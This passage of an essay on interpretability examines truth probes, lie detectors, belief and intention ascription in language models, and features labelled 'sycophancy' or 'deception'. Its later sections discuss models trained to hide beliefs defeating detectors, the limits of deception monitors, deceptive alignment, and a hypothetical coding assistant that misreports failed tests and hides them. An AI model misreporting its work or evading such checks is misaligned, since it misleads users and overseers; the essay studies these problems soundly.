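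But the feature that the specification describes exists only because of several choices. Templeton and colleagues chose the layer, the text, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and a random seed added an element of chance. They picked the middle layer partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. They trusted the loss as a guide because, with their chosen penalty, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have features that people could interpret. So although the loss has no term for content, they relied partly on judgements about content when they chose which loss to minimise.

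Formal measures for choosing a dictionary, such as reconstruction error and stability across seeds, can conflict, so a researcher who relies on them alone must still decide which matters more. In the experiments on GPT-2, the type of autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues used had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a less stable type at a similar level of sparsity. Deciding whether two dictionaries contain the same feature also requires a threshold, such as a similarity of 0.7. Stich faced the same difficulty when he had to say how alike two people's states must be to share a syntactic type.

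The formal description still has the advantage that anyone can check it once the researcher has stated the layer, the dictionary and the threshold. Even people who would have chosen a different dictionary will get the same answers if they use this one.

The advantage of the label is that it lets people guess what will happen before they run the model. Someone who read the label might expect a Greek sentence about a bridge in California to activate the feature, which nobody could foresee from the encoder's weights. A label that is a little too narrow could do more harm when the guess is about deception or sycophancy, for which Templeton and colleagues also labelled features. It would help if researchers published each label with the threshold at which they tested it and some passages just below that threshold.

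## Truth probes and the ascription of belief

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and label them afterwards. To find out what a language model believes, they usually start with the label "true" and train a probe to pick out activations that fit it. If the probe works on statements whose truth they know, they can run it on others and treat the result as a sign of what the model believes. Because a probe is applied to activations, it can at best detect a judgement that the model makes while processing a text, not a belief stored in the weights.

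Much of this research aims to detect lies. To lie is to state something one believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models needs evidence other than the model's output of what the model believes.

### Early probes and the word "not"

The main results from 2022 to 2024 come from models that developers have since replaced, but they show which mistakes are easy to make. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. They gave true and false sentences on six topics to two language models with about 7 billion weights each, and trained small neural networks on the activations from five layers. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the probes'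 accuracy as 71%, compared with 53% for asking the models directly whether each sentence was true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. The researcher turns each yes-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations on both.
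2. The researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
3. An algorithm looks for a direction that turns the activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, and that minimises the average of (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

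The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 add up to 1, but their loss is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers into the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's stayed above 82%. They took this as a sign that one can find out what a model knows independently of what it says.

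However, the loss has no term for truth. The opposite direction fits about equally well, so someone has to decide which end means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy. Any other property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would also give a low loss.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested both kinds of probe on negated sentences, as they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024). Azaria and Mitchell's data had included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Adding negations to a set of common facts reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Whatever the probes had detected correlated with truth only in the sentences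 Azaria and Mitchell had chosen.

### Simple statements and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, added negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or", and tested LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion weights on them.

One worry was that a truth probe might detect probable text instead of truth. Negation is a good test of this. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on the negated sentences. Probes trained only on which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly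 classified over 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones and added the result to the activations on a false statement. They then measured the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 0 means the intervention didn't change this difference, and an effect of 1 means it moved the difference from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction taken from plain and negated statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, was about as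 accurate at classifying the Spanish statements but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

The direction for probable text was bad at classifying truth, but it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same interventions. A researcher therefore can't conclude that a direction stands for truth just because moving activations along it changes the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction for probable text may have had these effects because truth and probability nearly always coincided in the Spanish statements they tested.

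### Why the early probes failed

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions where others had looked for one. They describe the activation on a statement as approximately

m + t·g + t·s·p,

where m is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement. The direction p reverses under negation.

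If we leave out the topic average, and suppose for simplicity that g and p have length 1 and are at right angles, the four kinds of statement have these positions:

| Statement | Along g | Along p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False, plain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on plain statements does best by using the sum, which separates the true ones from the false ones most widely. The sum is always 0 on negated statements, so the probe does no better than chance on them. This would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. A probe trained on both kinds has to use g.

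A classifier based on g was right about 94% of the time when Bürger and colleagues tested it on topics left out of its training. They also gave Llama 3 8B short role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has to sell a house with termites, and sorted its replies by hand. The classifier's training data contained no lies of this kind, but it correctly labelled about 94% of 104 clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

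Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in models from several developers, but they claim only that there are at least two. When they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. A model's activations therefore contain other information that correlates with truth on one subject but not in general, and a probe with narrow training data may pick it up. Bürger and colleagues did not test interventions.

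### "True" and "widely believed"

Negation rules out some alternatives to truth, such as probable text, but not others. Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, on the California coast. Many people get this wrong; suppose that most do.

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | San Diego is farther west than Chicago. | Reno is farther west than San Diego. |
| **False** | San Diego is farther west than Reno. | Chicago is farther west than San Diego. |

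A perfect probe for "true" and a perfect probe for "widely believed" disagree only on statements that are true but not widely believed, or widely believed but false. Researchers need statements that are uncontroversial and that the model surely knows about, so their datasets consist almost entirely of statements that are both true and widely believed, or neither. The two probes give identical results on these. Adding "not" makes no difference, because a statement like "Chicago is not farther west than San Diego" is also both true and widely believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Herrmann and Levinstein add other alternatives, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists.

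Consistency tests could sometimes distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what most people believe. If 60 people in 100 believe one claim and 60 believe another, but only 20 believe both, each claim has majority support but their conjunction doesn't. A probe that accepts both claims but rejects their conjunction would be suspect, because it may be tracking popular belief. This test works only for claims on which people disagree, and the usual datasets leave those claims out.

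Including statements from the other two cells would help to separate truth from popular opinion, but it wouldn't settle what the model believes. Suppose a probe classifies "San Diego is farther west than Reno" as true. The probe may be tracking popular opinion, or it may be correctly tracking the beliefs of a model that shares the popular mistake. A researcher would need other evidence about the model to tell which, such as whether it gives the right longitudes for the two cities.

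To investigate why a language model would encode truth, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones, and false with false. Telling true statements from false ones helped the network predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period of training, learned to separate true from false along a direction. The researchers found supporting evidence in ordinary language models. The same process could presumably produce a direction for "the sort of thing careful writers say", because careful writers' statements also tend to occur together.

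### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from probing simple statements to probing models that say false things for a reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger (2026), gave three language models instructions such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". They collected the models' false answers to factual questions and the true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants, then ran eight earlier probes on the resulting 8,916 answers.

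They score a probe by how often it ranks a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that it gets everything backwards. In the first test, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. A probe could then succeed just by noticing whether the model was playing a conspiracy theorist, so in a second test von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the conspiracy theorist's instructions. They also looked for other properties that the probes might be detecting. In one of these tests, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

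| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same role for both answers | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

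A score near 0.1 is much worse than guessing. It suggests that these probes had learned to detect something like "does what it is told", which usually goes along with truth because developers train assistants to be truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on cases in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so, as they admit, its perfect score on the last test is no surprise. Its success with the 15 different roles is more impressive. They warn that there are probably other confusions they haven't identified, which might make the new probe fail. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for confusions almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role.

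Models trained to hide their beliefs are harder still to assess. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. They then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, having checked for those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the checking had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

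### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They don't claim that language models meet these requirements, and say that if no representation meets them, ascribing beliefs to these models would probably not be very useful.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because beliefs are worth ascribing only if they help to explain why a model does well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare this with interpreting a stranger's language, where we must first assume that the stranger is right about obvious things like the weather. Probes for simple statements do well on accuracy, but testing for it makes mistaken beliefs hard to study.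 For example, von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their results can't show whether their probe would detect a sincere mistake.

A coherent representation treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and gives sensible results for statements joined by "and" or "or". The early probes failed badly at this. Bürger and colleagues' classifier generalised to joined statements and to German translations without training on either. But a highly accurate probe can still be quite incoherent. If a probe is right 94% of the time, and its errors on a statement and its negation are independent, it will classify both as true or both as false in about 11% of pairs, which is more often than most people contradict themselves about where cities are.

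Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's work, where plain and negated statements seemed to have different truth directions. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found largely explain this, since plain and negated statements share g. The poor results with role-playing are a more serious problem. A probe that works on geography and chemistry but fails when the model plays a character is uniform across subjects but not across situations, and lie detection needs both kinds of uniformity.

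There is least evidence for use, the requirement that the model rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. This requirement resembles one of Harding's tests but is harder to apply, because we know much better what a model should do with the information that a noun is plural than what it should do with a belief. An honest model and a deceitful one, for example, both benefit from true beliefs but use them for opposite purposes. The interventions of Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled statements as TRUE or FALSE, which is only one use of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better test, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation would affect the model's advice as well as its labels.

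### Whether degrees of belief answer the charge of vagueness

A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Stich would have agreed that this is a matter of degree, as he saw in the case of Mrs T, but he took that as a reason against using the concept of belief in science.

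The graded standard answers part of Stich's argument fairly well. He complained that whether two states count as the same belief depends on the conversation and on the speaker's own mind. A probe's accuracy on a published dataset and the size of an intervention's effect depend on neither. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model has beliefs can still get the same numbers. They don't need a sharp boundary between having a belief and lacking one to use these measurements, just as doctors don't need a sharp boundary between feverish and healthy patients to use a thermometer.

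Unlike a fever, however, belief needs at least four numbers to measure it. On topics left out of training, logistic regression did slightly better than the classifier of Bürger and colleagues (94.6% against 93.9%), but it did much worse on the role-playing lies. Which of the two directions is more belief-like depends on how much weight we give each result. Herrmann and Levinstein propose no weights, and someone who wants to sort encyclopedia entries would choose different ones from someone who wants to detect lies. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the scores separately. They could then drop the word "belief" from their results without losing any information, which is close to what Stich recommended, and Egan would probably call the word a gloss.

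The uniformity requirement depends more on the observer. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to us, and say that how a model meets it depends on the methods we have. If researchers invented a tool that could read a scattered and complicated representation of truth, a model that had seemed to lack uniformity would turn out to have it, although none of its weights had changed. This makes belief partly relative to the observer, as Stich said, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't think that is a reason to stop looking for it.

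We can allow that a state is a belief to some degree without knowing what it is a belief about. On the usual datasets, a probe that detects whether a statement is widely believed, rather than true, could score highly on all four criteria. Raising its scores from 90% to 95% wouldn't help us tell which property it detects.

### Belief and acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a cook who is fairly sure that a sauce contains no nuts may serve it to most guests but treat it as containing nuts when a guest has an allergy. The cook accepts different claims in the two cases while believing the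 same thing about the sauce.

Belief and acceptance both guide action, cover many subjects, and have to be reasonably consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance also varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on statements labelled true and false can't tell them apart, because nothing is at stake in any of the statements. Friedman and Duede think designing data that could separate them would be a research task in itself. They add that some philosophers think beliefs themselves are fragmented, so that a person may believe different things in different contexts. A few probe readings from one setting wouldn't reveal that.

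They therefore propose to start from behaviour in many different settings, as John Krakauer and colleagues urged neuroscientists to do in a 2017 paper. One of that paper's examples is fish that find their way with electric fields. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that whole-body signals are mainly for communication and that signals from prey reach a much smaller area. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

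Friedman and Duede say that a language model's environment is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Researchers should look for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one study that Friedman and Duede commend, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, many of their stated views shifted, and so did their choices. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything.

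Their objection is right about the existing datasets, but behaviour alone doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance very well either. Suppose a model that manages files reports that a backup is complete, but checks again before it deletes the originals. It may have accepted that the backup was complete without believing it. But people also double-check things they believe when a mistake would be serious. A probe might help. If its output for "the backup is complete" stayed the same as the stakes rose, while the model's behaviour changed, that would suggest a stable belief and a higher standard for acting on it. If the output fell, acceptance would be the better description. Researchers would first have to make sure that the probe wasn't just responding to talk of danger.

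The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues gives much the same results whatever role a model plays, as one would expect if it detected a belief. But they trained it on examples that rewarded it for ignoring instructions to answer falsely, so some of that stability comes from their choice of data. They had also already used behaviour to decide what the models believed, defining a model's "default belief" as the view it gives consistently in five separate samples when it is acting as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie.

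### Whether to say that a model believes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it. Somebody who believes that the last train has gone will tend to say so, call a taxi, and feel surprised if a train arrives. If a person has only some of these dispositions, there may be no simple answer to whether they believe it. On this view, a model that argued for banning plastic but kept choosing plastic forks would be an in-between case, and finding a truth direction inside it wouldn't change that. Schwitzgebel uses the term "belief*" for a state in an AI system that resembles belief but needn't be belief in the full human sense. The distinction is sensible because a language model may have many of the dispositions to speak and reason without any disposition to feel surprised.

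The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is more reluctant to use such words. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his claim that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time, because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that language models *can't* have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any of them do.

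Shanahan has also argued, with colleagues, that we should think of language models as playing characters, a point that is harder to dismiss. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was a hoax, von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie because it contradicts the assistant's default belief. They made that choice for safety, since a false claim can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. Someone who regards the assistant as just another character could accept all their measurements and still deny that the model lied, because the conspiracy theorist it was playing was sincere.

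## Planned rhymes and features named for deception: ascribing intentions

Even a perfect probe for belief would not show what a language model is trying to do. The best-known evidence that a model forms something like an intention comes from a rhyming couplet. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

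The model could have selected each word in turn and a rhyme only at the end, when there might be none that made sense. Or it could have selected "rabbit" first and then written the rest of the line to lead up to it. The researchers published evidence for the second possibility in 2025.

### The replacement model and the interventions

They used a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as a version of the network in which a more interpretable component replaces some of its parts. The method has three stages.

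1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the model's feed-forward blocks do to the activations, using only a few active features at a time.
2. They run the replacement model on a prompt and draw a graph of how its features affect one another and the output.
3. They go back to the original model and change its activations along the directions of particular features, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

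The third stage is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the original. The researchers estimated that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In the couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. In tests on other couplets, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time.

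### The finding in two versions

We could describe the result formally as follows. Unit R is active at the line break. Subtracting R's direction at that point lowers the probability that the next line will end with the string "rabbit", and changes the probabilities of the strings before it. Adding unit G's direction makes "green" the likely ending. Here we describe R by its effects on strings of letters, without claiming that R is about anything.

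The intentional version is that the model plans to end on "rabbit". It is shorter, and it makes several predictions that don't follow from the formal one:

1. The model will choose words that lead up to the planned ending, even for endings that nobody has tested.
2. If someone inserts an unexpected word halfway through the line, the model will try to get back to "rabbit".
3. Once the model has settled on "rabbit", the rejected "habit" will stop influencing the line.
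4. If the user says that the poem needn't rhyme after all, the model may drop "rabbit", because it no longer has a reason to end there.

The injected words support the first prediction, though about 30% of the time the model didn't end the line with the injected word. The line ending in "green" casts doubt on the fourth. A person who chose an ending for its rhyme would notice that "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", but the model still wrote a line leading to it. Perhaps the model never checks its chosen ending against the purpose of the line, or perhaps it checks when it chooses the ending, and the researchers bypassed that check by inserting the word afterwards.

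### Rhymes in other models

Later studies disagree about how common this is, partly because, as the forum post *axes of planning in llms partial lit review* points out, "planning" can mean several things. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a strict definition. An internal state counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept and also shapes the preceding text to fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, this ability increased with size. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

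Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three model families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes depended on them. The other models had the information at the line break but did not rely on it there, so probe results alone would have been misleading.

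By contrast, Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call this kind of planning universal and find it in models with as few as 1 billion weights. They steered the activations at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The difference in method may explain some of the disagreement. Steering can push activations further than they normally go, so it could make the activations at the line break determine the rhyme even in a model that normally computes the rhyme later.

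### Williams's criteria for an intention

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams checks whether anything inside language models has five properties that philosophers, mainly Michael Bratman, associate with human intentions. His two candidates are output features, which promote a certain output such as "rabbit", and function vectors, which represent a task. For example, a model given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up" will continue with "down". To get the function vector for this task, researchers average the output of each of the attention heads that matter most for it and add the averages together. If they insert this vector while a model processes the single word "common", the model produces "rare", even though the prompt contains no examples.

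Williams discusses his conclusions in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, and Friedman and Duede summarise them.

| Property | Human example | Williams's verdict on the two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: the state has the job of bringing something about | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing that there is some | Some evidence, depending on what gives a state its job |
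| Distant outcomes | Intending to retire in one's sixties | Fairly strong; effects at least ten tokens later |
| Abstraction: many different outcomes would satisfy it | Intending to get a well-paid job | Fairly strong |
| Commitment: it settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Choosing the cake over the diet | Weakest |
| Role in planning: it leads to further intentions and rules out conflicting ones | Booking tickets for next summer's holiday | Fairly strong in the interview, with caveats; less clear in Friedman and Duede's summary |

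*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) judged that models probably lacked the sustained, nested intentions of a professor who makes a particular point as part of giving a lecture. A rhyme planned ten tokens ahead is too small a case to test that judgement. An agent that writes software or sends emails over many steps would be a better test.

### Plans and forecasts

The first criterion, directive function, is harder to apply than it seems because philosophers use "function" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a state's function is whatever it contributes to the system's behaviour, and the "rabbit" feature clearly contributes to ending the line with "rabbit". In the stronger sense, which Millikan and Shea use, a state gets its function from its history.

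A language model first learns to predict the next word of texts that people wrote. It doesn't write anything at this stage, so training could only have favoured a state because it helped to predict that someone else's line would end in "rabbit", not because it led the model to write the word. Developers often train models further on text that the models generate, and this could give the same state a directive function in the stronger sense. Williams therefore suggests that such states may have directive functions in some models but not in others. As with Othello-GPT, examining the activations would not be enough to tell whether a particular model's states have them.

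The interventions also don't show whether the feature is a plan or a forecast. A reader of the first line who expects the second to end in "rabbit" will also expect words that lead up to "rabbit". If we could change the expected ending to "green", the reader would expect different words before it. A language model writes by choosing from the words it predicts, so changing its forecast changes what it writes. The researchers would have got the same results whether the feature meant "I will end on 'rabbit'" or "this line will end in 'rabbit'".

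One could test whether the feature is a plan or a forecast by giving the model other people's couplets to read. If the same feature is active at the line break when the model isn't going to write the second line, it is at least sometimes a forecast. Williams raises a related worry about states that arise while a model is still processing a prompt, when they aren't yet guiding any writing. Finding the feature in both cases would show that the name "planned word" describes one of its uses, but it wouldn't prove that the feature is never a plan, since a person might well use the same mental processes to read poetry and to write it.

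### Commitment and a second-best rhyme

A person can want to eat a cake and also want to lose weight, but once they intend to eat it, they have chosen. Williams finds that output features commit a model to one option less firmly. When a couplet could end in either of two words, the word the model doesn't use still affects how it writes the line. This counts against the third prediction above and is his main reason for saying that these states, if they are intentions, differ from ours.

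Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with an alternative in mind. Someone who intends to catch a train may choose a route to the station that passes the bus stop. The option of taking the bus affects the route, but the person still intends to take the train. Similarly, a model might favour words that would suit "habit" as well as "rabbit", in case "rabbit" doesn't fit.

This is a fair point about human intentions, but applying it to the model requires evidence that the alternative serves as a fallback. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model used "habit", but it still had the whole line to write. A better test would be to suppress "rabbit" halfway through the line. If the model had kept "habit" as a fallback, it should finish the line more smoothly with "habit" than with a rhyme that had no earlier influence. If it didn't, the influence of "habit"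 would look more like indecision.

Williams doubts that there is a clean yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions, and thinks it may be more informative to say which properties of an intention a state has. This resembles the graded standard for belief, and Stich would recognise it as a judgement of similarity. How many of the properties matter depends on the purpose. An auditor worried about a model's long-term goals would need evidence of commitment that a theorist of poetry could do without. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which Williams wrote with five colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of an artist and argues that all three may arise in some generative models.

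### What a "sycophancy" feature might be

A label such as "sycophancy" or "deception" is much harder to check than "rabbit", because anyone can see whether a line ends with the word "rabbit". Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet as sycophantic praise. When they amplified it and a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model praised the user extravagantly instead of correcting the claim.

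Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Similarly, a person who always agrees with the boss may never have thought of this as flattery. A feature that is active when the model flatters people may therefore be a sign of sycophancy without representing it, just as a flushed face is a sign of embarrassment. Chalmers allows that the model might instead have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't show which is the case.

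Comparing a feature's responses to two kinds of text can help show whether it represents the concept of sycophancy or marks a sycophantic way of writing. One text could be a dry encyclopedia article about courtiers who told kings what they wanted to hear, and the other a gushing reply, with no mention of sycophancy, to a bad poem. A feature that responds only to the article is a good candidate for the concept, while one that responds only to the reply is more likely to mark a way of writing. Amplifying the feature is less informative, because we would expect more flattery in either case.

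### Why deception requires more than a false statement

In the ordinary sense, to deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you take to be false. This requires a belief about the facts, some idea of what the other person will come to believe, and the intention to bring that about. A misprinted timetable has none of these, so it doesn't deceive people even if it makes them miss their trains. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether the most advanced models have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, so on their approach finding the right representation would not be enough.

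Suppose a coding assistant tells its user that all the tests passed when two failed. It may have misread the results. It may habitually end every job with good news. Or it may have read the results correctly and written the report so that the user wouldn't look at them. Only the third is deception, though the false statement is the same in all three cases.

A feature labelled "deception" could be tracking any of several things in such a system:

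| What the feature tracks | When it would be active | What an alarm would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deception as a subject | The model summarises a novel about a con man | Nothing is wrong |
| Somebody else's intention | The model warns a user about a fraudulent email | The model is doing its job |
| False or misleading text | The model plays a liar in a story, or misreports the tests out of habit | The text may mislead, whether or not the model intends it to |
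| The model's own aim | The model hides the failed tests from its user | The model is deceiving the user |

The second row is a realistic possibility, because models represent what people are trying to do. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that six models from four families represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the message didn't state it. The models didn't reliably act on this information. So if we find an intention represented inside a model, we still don't know whose intention it is or whether the model will act on it.

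Templeton and colleagues tested one of their labels by amplifying a feature for secrecy. In its written reasoning before answering, the model then planned to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can produce deceptive text, but not that it is active whenever, or only when, the model deceives someone without this intervention. The researchers warned against reading too much into such features, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

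### What a monitor can establish

A company could run a monitor that raises an alarm when a feature of this kind is strongly active. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and that the feature is strongly active on 18 of these and on 2% of the other 9,980. The monitor will raise about 218 alarms, and only about 8% of them will be real. Someone who hears that "the deception feature was active" will probably think the chance that the model is deceiving its user is much higher than 8%.

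The monitor may still be useful, since reading 218 replies is easier than reading 10,000. But its usefulness depends on its error rates, whatever the monitor is called, and researchers have to measure those on cases where they already know what the model was doing. For misleading reports about tests, they could measure how often the monitor flags reports that contradict results the model has just read. That would test a narrower claim than that the monitor detects deception, and one much easier to check.

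An inactive feature is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A model with a habit of reporting good news could mislead people without using any concept of deception, so a monitor for that concept would miss it. If researchers found the feature in stories about con men, they also can't assume that it would activate when the model itself deceives someone. The lie detectors that learned to detect obedience instead of falsehood also worked well on the data their designers first tried.

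### Whether auditors need to know a model's goals

The case for intentional labels is strongest in safety work. Chalmers observes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An auditor can't tell which from a list of active concepts. The auditor also urgently needs to know whether a model believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one, and the list doesn't show that either.

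Knowing a goal also helps an auditor predict behaviour that no test has covered. If a coding assistant aims to stop its user from finding out about the failed tests, we should expect it to leave them out of its summary, and perhaps to discourage the user from running them again. These actions have little in common as text, so an auditor who knew only which unit raised the probability of "all tests passed" would have no reason to look for them. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks an explanation in terms of goals can give reasons and generalisations that the algorithm doesn't make clear.

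The same power to generalise makes a wrong label harmful. If the assistant merely has a habit of reporting good news, an auditor who believes it has a hidden goal will look for a cover-up and may retrain the model to be less secretive, which would not change the habit. Barez and colleagues argue for looking inside models because ordinary behavioural safety measures can miss sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They also warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. When a feature has a frightening or reassuring name, people can easily think they understand it better than they do.

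Researchers can study a model's intentions without starting from a named feature. Ward and colleagues (2024) use a formal model of causes to define an agent's intentions in terms of its reasons for choosing as it does, and apply the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. An auditor could apply the same idea to the coding assistant by changing what a false report would achieve. Concealment is a poor explanation if the assistant still reports success when the user can already see the failed tests. It is a better one if the assistant misreports them only when the user can't see them, and the auditor could then check whether the "deception" feature is active in just those cases.

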